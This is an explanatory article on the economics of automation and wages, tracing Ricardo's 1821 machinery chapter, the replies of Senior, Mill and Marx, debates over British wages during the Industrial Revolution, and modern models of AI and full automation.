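# When automation permanently lowers wages: the conditions from Ricardo to advanced AI

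## What it means for automation to lower wages

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people did before. Spinning and weaving machines displaced artisans during the Industrial Revolution, and tractors and combine harvesters displaced farm laborers in the twentieth century. Since the 1980s, industrial robots have taken over much of the welding, painting and assembly in factories. Wages in industrial countries still rose through most of the twentieth century, but economists have argued since the early nineteenth century over whether labor-saving machines can leave workers permanently worse off. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more urgent by extending automation to office work and research.

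The wage here is the real wage, which is what an hour of work buys. If pay rises 5 percent in a year and prices rise 8 percent, the real wage has fallen.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who say machines will lower wages may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that automation lowers wages can mean that the average wage falls and stays lower or, more narrowly, that some workers' wages fall. Suppose 100 workers each earn 60, and a machine takes over the work of ten. Those ten end up in jobs that pay 30, while the other ninety now earn 70. The average has risen to 66, yet ten people have lost half their pay. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) used formal models to ask whether new technology can harm the average worker or even all workers, and they allow for cases in which the average rises while most workers lose.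 They count the jobless as earning nothing, so the average cannot rise just because the worst-paid have dropped out of work. The distinction matters for policy. In the example, the ninety gain 900 in total and the ten lose 300, so a tax on the winners' pay could compensate every loser with money left over. If the average falls, no transfer among workers can restore everyone's former pay.

Another claim is about the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it for the United States by dividing workers' compensation by output over the same period (*Labor share of output has declined since 1947*, 2017). The agency put it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). When the labor share falls, workers receive a smaller part of the total, but whether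 they can buy less depends on how the total has changed.

The mildest claim is that wages fall only while the economy adjusts. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates one such episode, where AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do all the work people can do. A burst of automation makes labor abundant and wages collapse. Investment then catches up, labor becomes scarce again, and wages resume rising along with output. Such an adjustment is temporary, though it could last long enough to ruin someone's working life. To isolate the permanent effect, economists often compare steady states, in which the stock of machines has settled at a constant level. Caselli and Manning, for example, compare an economy with better technology to one with worse technology and leave out the transition between them.

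Hardly any economist denies that machines have cut some workers' pay, or that the adjustment can be painful. The lasting dispute is about how automation affects the average wage in the long run.

### Output per worker times the labor share

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write it as w = λ(Y/L), where w is the wage, λ the labor share, Y output and L the quantity of labor.

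In an economy where each worker produces 100 a year and the labor share is 60 percent, the average wage is 60. If machines raise output per worker to 200, the wage rises to 80 with a labor share of 40 percent, stays at 60 with a share of 30 percent, and drops to 50 with a share of 25 percent. The labor share can fall by up to half before the wage falls if output per worker doubles, and by up to nine tenths if output per worker rises tenfold. Forecasts of enormous growth are therefore not enough to predict whether wages will rise. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that machines able to do essentially all work would make output grow explosively and the labor share plummet, so wages could rise or fall.

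The arithmetic also explains how American wages could grow while the labor share shrank. In the figures Autor and Kausik cite, the share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Output per hour had to rise by only 16 percent over those 32 years, or about half a percent a year, to offset that fall, and actual growth was well above that. However, workers buy consumer goods, while output also includes machines and buildings. If consumer prices rise faster than the prices of output as a whole, real wages grow more slowly than the formula implies.

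Autor and Kausik make the bolder argument that the fall in the labor share itself raised wages, because the technology that caused it raised output by more than enough to compensate. They estimate that the fall accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise the average wage in all twelve industrial countries they examined. The estimate is fragile because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the unit of measurement. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could turn the estimated gain into a loss. Autor and Kausik also warn that if companies' growing market power has pushed the labor share down, the fall would lower wages directly.

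### Why an hour of work earns what it does

The formula relates the wage to two totals but does not explain either. Economists explain the wage by the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more unit of labor. Suppose that four bakers with one oven make 200 loaves a day and that five make 230. The fifth baker's marginal product is 30 loaves. If bakers earned less than that, a rival bakery could profit by offering them more, and if they earned more, the owner would make more by employing only four. Because the bakers are interchangeable, competition pushes the pay of all five toward 30 loaves each. Ignoring the cost of flour, the bakers together earn 150 loaves and the owner of the oven gets the other 80. The labor share is 150 out of 230, or 65 percent, which equals the marginal product, 30, divided by output per baker, 46.

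Suppose the owner then installs an automated line that makes 1,000 loaves with four bakers and 1,010 with five. Output per baker rises from 46 to 202, but the marginal product falls from 30 to 10, and under competition the wage falls with it. Automation lowers wages whenever it lowers the output added by one more worker, no matter how much it raises average output per worker. Real employers have some power to pay less than the marginal product, but Trammell, in an essay on wages after full automation, notes that this makes no essential difference as long as pay stays within some fraction of the marginal product.

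Whether a machine raises or lowers the marginal product of labor depends partly on how well it can replace workers. An oven and a baker are complements, because a second oven gives the fifth baker more to do and a baker without an oven makes no bread. A self-checkout till and a cashier are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms change the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Perfect substitutes replace each other at a fixed rate, as when one till always does the work of two cashiers.

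Capital that substitutes for labor need not lower wages. In a formula from Trammell's essay, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, output equals (√K + √L)², where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labor. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. Raising capital to 9 increases output to 16 and the wage to 4, while the labor share falls from 50 to 25 percent. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, so that output is K + L, the same increase in capital raises output from 2 to 10 and leaves the wage at 1. The extra capital does not lower the wage in either case. For the wage to fall, something else must change, such as the technology. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a kind of capital. In its model, more AI lowers the labor share at any elasticity above 1, but lowers the wage only above a higher elasticity, outside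 the range of existing estimates. Those estimates describe past technology, however, and it is uncertain whether AI will make capital a much closer substitute for people.

If a baker opens a second, identical shop, the two together should bake twice as much. Economists call this constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Caselli and Manning give the usual justification, that a producer can always copy what already works. But a farmer who doubles the laborers and tractors on the same field will not double the harvest, because each laborer and tractor has less land to work with. Production then shows decreasing returns to labor and tractors. The land is a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase.

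Automation's effect on wages can change over time through capital accumulation, the growth of the stock of machines, buildings and computers as people save and invest. A baker who saves part of each month's takings for another oven is accumulating capital, provided the savings exceed the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. When a new machine makes investment unusually profitable, owners keep adding to the stock until the extra profit disappears. This can undo an initial fall in wages, because people are needed to work with the added capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, shows that under competition and constant returns, more capital always raises wages if technology stays the same, but may not if abundant capital leads firms to automate more.

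### When machines take over a task

Making a shirt involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use this example in *Automation and New Tasks* to treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by capital. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which affects labor demand in two opposing ways. The displacement effect lowers labor demand because machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production increases output and incomes. When shirts become cheaper, customers spend the money they save on haircuts and restaurant meals, which people must provide. In the wage formula, the productivity effect raises output per worker and the displacement effect lowers the labor share.

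Whether automation lowers wages depends largely on how much money it saves. Suppose a weaver costs 20 dollars an hour and two machines could do the same job, one for 19 dollars an hour and the other for 2. Either machine displaces the weaver, but the first saves 1 dollar an hour and the second saves 18, so only the second leaves customers with much more to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so technologies" are more likely to harm labor than brilliant ones, and they cite automated customer service as a likely example of the so-so kind.

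Farming in nineteenth-century America shows the two effects at work in a whole economy. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Demand for labor in the country as a whole still grew, because activity shifted to industry, where workers received a larger share of output, and because industry created new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage the reinstatement effect, because it brings labor back into production. By their estimate, displacement reduced American labor demand by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and reinstatement added 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 percent. They did not observe tasks directly, but inferred displacement and reinstatement from movements in each industry's labor share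 that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, so a fall caused by market power would be counted as displacement.

### Three conditions for a lasting fall

The productivity effect need not dominate. Yet Caselli and Manning prove, as other economists had in simpler settings, that better technology cannot lower the average wage if there is only one kind of labor, markets are competitive, and both returns to scale and the interest rate are constant. A permanent fall therefore requires a violation of these assumptions or a case the proof does not cover, and Korinek and Suh bring together the three main possibilities.

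Automation can permanently lower wages in three cases. In the first, capital accumulation lags behind automation, so machines take over tasks faster than investment equips people for the work that remains. In the second, production depends on a factor in fixed supply, such as land or a mineral, and its owners collect the gains as machines multiply. The third is full automation, in which machines can do every task people do, cheaply enough to be worth using, and human work loses the scarcity that has so far given it its price.

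## Ricardo's case against machinery, 1817–1821

In 1821, David Ricardo, a retired stockbroker and member of Parliament, added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817. The chapter gives a numerical example in which a machine cuts the demand for labor by more than half while its owner earns as much as before. Until shortly before the third edition came out, Ricardo had denied that machines could do this.

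### The view Ricardo gave up

Ricardo had believed that labor-saving machinery benefited everyone, apart from the trouble of moving workers and capital between trades. He illustrated his old reasoning with stockings. If better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many, half the workers lose their jobs. But the capital that employed them still exists, and its owner wants to earn a profit on it, so he hires the same number of people to make something else. People will buy the new product because, as Adam Smith had observed, their desire for furniture, clothes and ornaments has no clear limit. Money wages therefore stay the same while goods become cheaper, so real wages rise.

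According to Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Ricardo wrote in an essay on profits that improved machinery tends to raise real wages, and in 1819 he told Parliament that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour." Yet the real wages of Britain's handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Ricardo's theory allowed for such losses only as a temporary inconvenience.

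Ricardo gave a further argument in a March 1820 letter to the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch, quoted in Ishii's *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018). If one employer installs a steam engine because it is slightly cheaper than workers, and wages then fall, no other employer will want an engine. Any fall in wages would thus stop the spread of the machines that caused it. This argument works for an engine that is barely cheaper than the workers, but if the engine does the job for half the cost, wages could fall by almost half before employers lost interest in it.

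### Barton's two kinds of capital

The stocking argument rests on the assumption that capital which once paid wages will go on paying them. John Barton, an English economist, attacked this assumption in an 1817 pamphlet on the condition of the laboring classes, which Karl Marx later quoted at length in *Theories of Surplus Value*. Barton distinguished fixed capital, such as buildings and machines, from circulating capital, which includes the money and goods that employers pay out as wages. He argued that building a machine employs as many people as any other use of the same sum, but that the finished machine no longer adds to the demand for labor, which depends on circulating capital and on what people spend out of their incomes.

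Barton expected fixed capital to make up a growing share of total capital as countries developed. He reckoned that a piece of British muslin required at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar piece made in India, and perhaps a thousand times as much. In the extreme case, a nation could put all its yearly savings into machines, and its growing wealth would create no new demand for labor. He thought employers hired workers when wages were low relative to the price of goods and tried to do everything by machinery when wages were high.

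The pamphlet also included figures showing that weekly farm pay rose from 6 to 9 shillings between 1742–1752 and 1795–1799. The price of wheat more than doubled over the same period, so the real wage measured in wheat fell by more than a third, from 102 pints a week to 65. Barton blamed the fall mainly on precious metals from American mines, which had raised prices faster than wages, so the figures don't test his theory of machines.

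It is uncertain how much Barton influenced Ricardo. Marx thought that Barton's pamphlet had prompted Ricardo's change of mind. Liberty Fund's introduction finds no sign that it influenced him when it came out, and in an 1820 letter to McCulloch he attacked an article that had endorsed Barton's ideas. That autumn, in notes on a new book by Thomas Malthus, who had quoted Barton, Ricardo accepted that the demand for labor depends on the part of capital that pays wages. John Lewis Mallet gave another explanation in his diary. Ricardo had told him that an objection Mallet raised as his dinner guest led to the new chapter. By March 1821 Malthus knew that Ricardo had changed his views, and the new edition went on sale in May.

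In the chapter, Ricardo quoted Barton's argument in a note and praised the essay, but he found it hard to imagine that capital could grow without any increase in the demand for labor. He conceded only that demand would grow more slowly than capital. He also went further than Barton, who had written about machines that fail to create jobs, by setting out to show that a machine could destroy them.

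### The £20,000 example

In Ricardo's account, wages depend on a stock of food and other necessities left over from the year before, not on the marginal product of labor. Employers pay workers from this stock because workers have to eat before the year's output is ready. Economists later called it the wage fund. The number of people an employer can hire equals the wage fund divided by the yearly wage, so anything that shrinks the fund reduces employment or pay.

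The capitalist in the example is a farmer who also manufactures necessities. He has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools that stay in good repair and £13,000 is the wage fund. Over the year his workers produce necessities worth £15,000. He sets aside £13,000 for the next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a profit of 10 percent on his capital. Ricardo calls the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce. For a whole country, the net produce includes landlords' rent as well as profit.

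Then the capitalist puts half his men to work for a year on building a machine, while the other half produce necessities as usual.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Year with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine at the start | – | – | £7,500 |
| Wage fund at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
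| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

No one loses a job while the machine is being built, because the capitalist pays all the men their usual wages out of last year's stock. But only half of them are producing food to replace what they eat, while the other half build the machine. At the end of the year the capitalist is as rich as before, but £7,500 of his wealth is now a machine, which he cannot pay out as food. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages, 58 percent less than the £13,000 he started with. If a year's wage is £25, he can now employ 220 people, down from 520.

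Those 220, with the help of the machine, produce £7,500 a year. This is just enough to replace the wage fund and pay the £2,000 profit, so the new arrangement can continue indefinitely and gives no reason to rehire the other 300. Output per worker has risen from about £29 to £34, but total output has halved because far fewer people are working.

At the end of the year the capitalist recovers what he spent on wages, and he cares about the £2,000 he earns on top. Ricardo argued that as long as this net income does not fall, it does not matter to the capitalist whether the gross income is £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000. He may even gain, since cheaper goods let his £2,000 buy more. Workers, however, live on the part of the gross produce that goes to wages. Ricardo traced his earlier mistake to the belief that whenever a society's net income rises, its gross income must rise too.

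The example is about jobs, because the wage stays the same and the number of workers falls. If all 520 people stayed and competed for the £5,500, each would get about £10.60 instead of £25. Ricardo expected such competition to lower wages, as he said it did when discharged soldiers looked for work after a war. But his 1820 argument then applies again, because employers might prefer people to machines at such low pay. Knut Wicksell later used falling wages to reject the claim that output would shrink, while Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo in an article called "Ricardo Was Right!"

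The loss can spread beyond one trade. If a cloth manufacturer brings in a machine and dismisses workers, he no longer needs the food he used to get from farmers in exchange for cloth and pass on as wages. The farmers, who grew that food to get cloth, must now move some of their capital into making cloth themselves. Less food and cloth reach workers, and the demand for labor falls.

Ricardo drew four conclusions. First, a useful machine always increases the net produce measured in goods, but competition lowers prices, so the money value of that produce is soon no higher than before. Second, owners will adopt any machine that increases the net produce, even if the gross produce falls. Third, the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error" and agrees with correct economics. Fourth, if the net produce grows so much that the gross produce does not fall,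 every class gains. Workers then benefit because the rich hire more servants and save more, and because the things that wages buy are cheaper.

### Horses and servants

Ricardo's example of horses shows that gross produce is an imperfect guide to how workers fare. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that feeding horses the food of fifty of them would give him a larger harvest, even after he pays interest on the cost of the horses, so he replaces the fifty men with horses. Both the net and the gross produce may rise, but the demand for labor still falls because part of the larger harvest feeds the horses. The men keep their livelihood only if the farmer's income grows enough for him to employ them as well as the horses, and they would then work in manufacturing or as servants, since the farm no longer needs them.

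Horses, unlike looms, eat what the land grows, so they compete with workers for food as well as for work. In his notes on Malthus, Ricardo imagined horses doing almost all the work of men, and suggested that this would greatly reduce the demand for labor even if output rose.

How landlords and capitalists spend their gains also affects workers. A landlord who spends £10,000 on furniture and carriages gives work to the people who make them. If he spends it on food and clothing instead, he gives work to about as many, and he can then use the food and clothing to keep servants. Ricardo concluded that workers should want the rich to spend on servants rather than luxuries. He made the same point about soldiers, whom taxes support in wartime. When peace comes and taxpayers spend the money on wine and furniture instead, the discharged soldiers compete for jobs and pull wages down.

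### The limits Ricardo set

Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery, and he gave several reasons why the damage would usually be smaller than in his example. To make the principle clear, he had supposed that someone suddenly invents a machine and employers adopt it widely. In reality, inventions come gradually and mostly determine how people invest new savings. A capitalist who pays for the £7,500 machine out of several years' profits leaves his £13,000 wage fund intact and dismisses no one. The demand for labor grows more slowly than it otherwise would, but does not fall.

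Even where a machine reduces the wage fund, later saving can restore it. Cheaper goods let the capitalist live as well as before on less money and save the rest, and Ricardo thought that these yearly savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the income originally lost. How long this takes depends on how the savings are invested. Suppose the capitalist in the example saves half his profit every year and always earns 10 percent. If he puts all his savings into wages, the wage fund is back at £13,000 in about seven years. If he divides them between equipment and wages in the same proportions as his existing capital, it takes about eighteen. By then the same rate of saving without the machine would have raised the wage fund to about £31,000. So the machine must increase saving considerably for workers to end up better off than they would have been without it.

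Ricardo also expected economic growth to favor machines. As population grows, farmers have to work poorer soil, so food becomes more expensive and money wages rise. Machines do not rise in price as much, so employers put a larger share of their capital into them. He thought this explained why England, where food was expensive, had more reason to use machinery than America, where food was cheap. He expected the demand for labor to keep growing, but more slowly than capital.

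Ricardo's last reason for not discouraging machinery was foreign competition. If a country discouraged machines, its capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home. Capital invested in machinery at home, he argued, must still create some jobs, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men," and people have to build it too. Under full automation, machines would need no people to run or build them.

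With these qualifications, Ricardo withdraws much of what the example seems to establish. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, observes that Ricardo appears to be on both sides of the question, even within the same chapter. But his claims are compatible if the example describes what can happen and the qualifications describe what he expected to happen most of the time.

### A reconstruction with land

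It is unclear in Ricardo's example why a capitalist would build a machine that leaves his profit unchanged, and why the better technique does not raise the rate of profit above 10 percent, as it normally would. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, looked for assumptions under which Ricardo's exact figures hold and found them in his theory of rent.

In that theory, farmers use land of different qualities. The poorest land in use, called the marginal land, yields only enough to cover wages and ordinary profit, so it earns no rent. Better land yields more, and farmers compete for it until the difference goes to the landlord. Freni and Salvadori suppose three qualities of land and measure everything in corn. On each, a farmer invests 100, of which 65 goes to wages and 35 to equipment that never wears out. The harvest is 117.5 on the best land, 80 on the middling land and 75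 on the poorest. Wages and a profit of 10 use up the whole harvest on the poorest land, so landlords collect no rent there. They collect 42.5 on the best land and 5 on the middling.

The machine works only on the middling land. The first farmer to use it earns more than 10 percent, which gives him a reason to build it. Other farmers then bid up the rent of that land until the extra profit is gone. The rate of profit is set on the poorest land, where nothing has changed, so capitalists again earn 10 percent and landlords receive the whole gain. The wages paid on each kind of land, derived from Freni and Salvadori's figures, show where employment changes.

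| Land | Wages before the machine | Wages after |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Middling | 3,250 | 0 |
| Poorest in use | 8,450 | 4,200 |
| Total | 13,000 | 5,500 |

The machine replaces every worker on the middling land. Yet more than half the lost wages, 4,250 out of 7,500, had been paid on the poorest land, where the machine is of no use. Farmers have less capital left to hire workers there because so much of it is now tied up in the machine.

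The fall in employment lasts because the machine is assumed not to suit the marginal land. If it did, the rate of profit would rise above 10 percent. Freni and Salvadori assume that capitalists save only when profit is above that level, so they would start saving, and employment would begin to rise again as capital grew. In an economy that is already growing, they argue, the displaced workers find jobs as it expands, and the harm is limited to some temporary unemployment and a period of slower growth. In Ricardo's example, the fall lasts because capital does not grow and because landowners, who own the fixed factor, collect the gain without investing it.

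Landlords' spending could still make up for the loss. If they buy luxuries made by labor alone, total employment recovers only if the machine brings them at least 8,250 a year in extra rent, more than half the original gross produce of 15,000. If making the luxuries also takes equipment, farmers may move capital out of corn to produce them, and employment can stay lower even with that much extra rent.

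The cloth example is harder to defend. Freni and Salvadori give a farmer and a clothier 20,000 of capital each and find that total wages fall from 26,000 to 18,500, or 29 percent. The figures are exact only if the machine is no more profitable than the old method. Otherwise the rate of profit rises, because workers wear the cloth and making it more cheaply lowers the cost of employing them. They call this assumption too strong, but see no reason why a slightly better machine could not also reduce employment, provided the new saving it prompts is too small to make up the loss.

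Freni and Salvadori also deny that the strong assumptions make such cases rare, since the assumptions serve mainly to isolate the effect. That is logically fair, but they offer no evidence on how many machines of Ricardo's day were of this kind. Gradual adoption, which Ricardo thought normal, would weaken the effect. While only a few farmers have the machine, the rent of the middling land does not rise, so they keep the extra profit and their capital grows. Freni and Salvadori expect employment to settle between 5,500 and 13,000. They do not work out how it would get there, and the outcome would depend on how much of the extra profit the farmers saved and how much of those savings went into wages.

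## The replies to Ricardo and British wages, 1821–1870

The new chapter dismayed McCulloch, whom Ricardo had assured a year earlier that falling wages would halt the spread of machines. In June 1821 McCulloch wrote to Ricardo that if the argument was sound, the laws against the Luddites, who had smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, were a disgrace. He went on defending the view Ricardo had given up, that machines make goods cheaper and customers then buy more of them or spend the savings on other things that people have to make. Economists call this the compensation theory, because the new jobs are supposed to compensate for the lost ones.

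The theory assumes that the savings soon pay for labor somewhere else. In Ricardo's example they cannot, because however much the customers save, the employer has less food and clothing to pay wages with. The theory also fails if machines make everything the customers buy. As Acemoglu and Johnson recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 30, 1821, that there would be no demand for labor if machinery could do all the work.

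### Senior and Mill on who pays for the machine

Nassau Senior, Oxford's first professor of political economy, accepted Ricardo's logic but thought it had no practical importance. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), he argued that machinery can reduce the wage fund only if building it takes people away from producing what workers consume, or if the machine itself consumes what workers would have consumed.

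Senior gives a simpler example than Ricardo's of how building a machine can shrink the fund that pays workers. An employer has enough food and clothing to pay 26 workers for a year. Twenty of them produce the same amount again, and the other six make things for the employer's own use. One year he has ten of the twenty build a machine, so the other ten produce wages for only 13 people. From then on, seven men and the machine produce wages for 13 every year, and six men still work for his benefit. He is as well off as before, but the fund has halved.

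Senior blamed the labor needed to build the machine, not the machine's power to replace labor. If the machine had produced wages for thirty workers, the fund would have grown as soon as it started running. The employer could also have paid for the machine out of his profits by having five of his six personal workers build it over two years. It would still have taken ten years of labor, but without reducing the output of food and clothing.

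Horses are the machines that consume workers' food. Suppose that five horses do the work of ten farmhands and eat as much as eight. A farmer who used to feed 26 people can now feed only 18, but eight of them work for his own benefit instead of six, so he gains. Senior thought such cases were causing much of the distress in Ireland at the time. He expected the suffering to be short, because better farming would soon raise the total harvest.

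He knew of no case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's output. Owners paid for most machines out of profits or rent, and the machines produced far more than they cost. Average British consumption of cotton cloth rose from 227 million yards a year in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828. These figures count against Ricardo's example, in which output falls, but they do not show that cloth workers earned more. According to a table that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, a family of handloom weavers near Colne in Lancashire could earn about 26 shillings a week in 1816–1820 and only about 16 in 1824–1828.

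John Stuart Mill conceded more in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined a farmer who pays 2,000 quarters of corn in wages and harvests 2,400, a profit of 20 percent. The farmer then spends half of his 2,000 quarters on a permanent improvement to the land, after which he needs only half as many workers. If the improved land yields 1,500 quarters, he recovers the 1,000 he now pays in wages and earns 500, or 25 percent on his original capital. Unlike Ricardo's capitalist, he therefore has a reason to make the improvement, although the harvest has shrunk by 900 quarters and half his workers have lost their jobs.

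Mill still thought the danger was small. Acypreste and Mollo (2021), in *A questão da maquinaria em Ricardo, Marx e Wicksell*, attribute to him a version of Ricardo's argument that owners usually introduce improvements gradually and pay for them out of a growing yearly income. Mill also thought the state was responsible for protecting the workers who lost their livelihoods for everyone else's benefit.

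Senior and Mill both assume that owners pay for their machines by saving out of income. In that case, as Ricardo had noted, the wage fund grows more slowly but does not shrink. Wages catch up only if the machine raises output and owners save part of the gain and spend it on labor.

### Marx's reserve of the unemployed

Karl Marx denied that the savings were meant for the displaced workers. In the early 1860s he discussed a passage in which Ricardo imagined ten men turning a corn mill until wind or water replaces them. Ricardo had written that the "funds destined for their maintenance" would remain intact. Marx replied that the change frees the money that customers save on cheaper flour and the money that the miller used to pay the ten men. Either sum may pay somebody's wages, but neither has any natural connection with these ten, who may "become paupers, starve etc." The miller may build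 another mill or lend out the money. Merchants may export the food that the men used to eat, or rich households may feed servants with it.

Marx also rejected the claim that displaced workers could find jobs building the machines. Suppose a machine lasts a year, costs £5,000 and replaces 100 men who earn £50 each. If the machine maker earns a 10 percent profit, about £455 of the price is profit. The remaining £4,545 could pay at most 91 men, and in practice fewer, because some of it goes on materials and worn-out equipment. Making machines therefore cannot by itself replace all the lost jobs, though the calculation leaves out the people who produce the materials and those who supply whatever the machine maker buys with his profit.

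Marx's larger claim was that machinery always creates what he called a reserve army of unemployed workers, whose competition for jobs strengthens employers. As Acypreste and Mollo explain his theory, when capital grows quickly, employers hire more people, wages rise and profits fall. Employers respond by introducing machines, which put people out of work again and bring wages back down. Ricardo had also expected high wages to encourage machinery, but Marx argued that this happens in a regular cycle that keeps wages from rising for long.

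Marx assumed that capitalists would reinvest their profits, and he expected them to put a growing share of the money into machines and materials and a shrinking share into wages. Suppose a country's capital doubles from 100 to 200 while the share that pays wages falls from a half to a quarter. Total wages stay at 50, so if the number of workers has grown by a fifth, each earns a sixth less. If capital triples instead, total wages reach 75 and each worker earns a quarter more. So even on Marx's assumptions, wages fall only if capital grows too slowly to make up for the shift toward machines. By the time he was writing, Britain had been mechanizing for about eighty years.

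### How far British wages lagged behind

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period when wages lagged behind output per worker after him. According to the estimates Allen used, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but the average wage by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the wage by 123 percent. Based on his growth rates for shorter periods, the worst of the pause was between 1800 and 1830.

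| Period | Growth of output per worker (% a year) | Growth of the real wage (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen also found that the labor share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Over the same period, the profit share rose from 20 percent to more than 40, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20.

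These figures have been challenged. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 and got 39 percent by Allen's method and 38 percent with newer data. Wage growth is much less certain. Crafts puts it at 12 percent on Charles Feinstein's index, 18 percent on Allen's own, 35 percent on one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5 percent on Gregory Clark's. On Feinstein's index, workers received a small part of the gains from growth, but on Clark's, their wages grew faster than output per worker.

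Feinstein and Clark largely agree about how much money workers earned, but they disagree about prices after 1815, above all the price of bread, which took up a large part of a working family's budget. Clark estimated it from the price of wheat because he thought the quality of bread had declined. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen preferred the recorded prices of a loaf whose quality was fixed by law. He adopted some of Clark's improvements, including a better series for rents, and still ended up much closer to Feinstein. Between 1815 and 1851, the average real wage rose by 51 percent on Clark's index, 25 percent on Allen's and 21 percent on Feinstein's. Acemoglu and Johnson, who compare the three, side with Allen because he relies more on prices that people actually paid. Recorded bread prices seem to be better evidence than an inference from wheat, so the lower estimates of wage growth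 are more credible.

Even these estimates may overstate how much workers' lives improved, because they measure only earnings. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependents and the costs of living in towns. By this broader measure, an ordinary working-class family's standard of living was less than 15 percent higher in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

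Crafts accepts that wages lagged behind output per worker, but denies that the labor share fell as Allen claims. To calculate the labor share, he divides money wages by the prices of everything Britain produced rather than the prices of what workers bought. Measured this way, pay rose by 44 percent between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker. The labor share was 61 percent in 1770, 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 percent of national income between 1770 and 1860 at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 to 9 percent.

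The two ways of measuring pay give different results because British factories mainly lowered the price of goods such as cotton cloth, much of which was exported, while workers spent most of their money on food. A unit of British exports bought 44 percent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801, so some of the benefit from British machines went to foreign customers. Wage growth did pause when pay is adjusted with Allen's or Feinstein's price index, but the transfer from workers to capitalists that Engels condemned is much less certain.

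It is also doubtful that machines caused much of the pause. Crafts estimates that steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, because there were still few engines and they burned a lot of coal. Meanwhile, the population was growing by 1.13 percent a year, about three times as fast as before 1770. Based on how wages had responded to population in earlier centuries, Crafts calculates that this faster growth would have lowered wages by about 25 percent by 1820. Instead, they rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820. On this reading, new technology helped to prevent a fall in the average wage, even though some machines ruined particular trades.

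### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines at first made the handloom weavers prosperous. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795, the best machines had cut this to 300. Cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment. The number of handloom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820 (Allen 2017, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*). Their weekly pay rose from just over 6 shillings in 1770 to a peak of 23 shillings in 1805. The next table shows what happened afterward, using figures that Acemoglu and Johnson take from the statistician George Henry Wood.

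| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay (shillings) | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20.00 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8.25 | 126,000 |
| 1831 (pay for 1830) | 240,000 | 6.25 | 187,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 |

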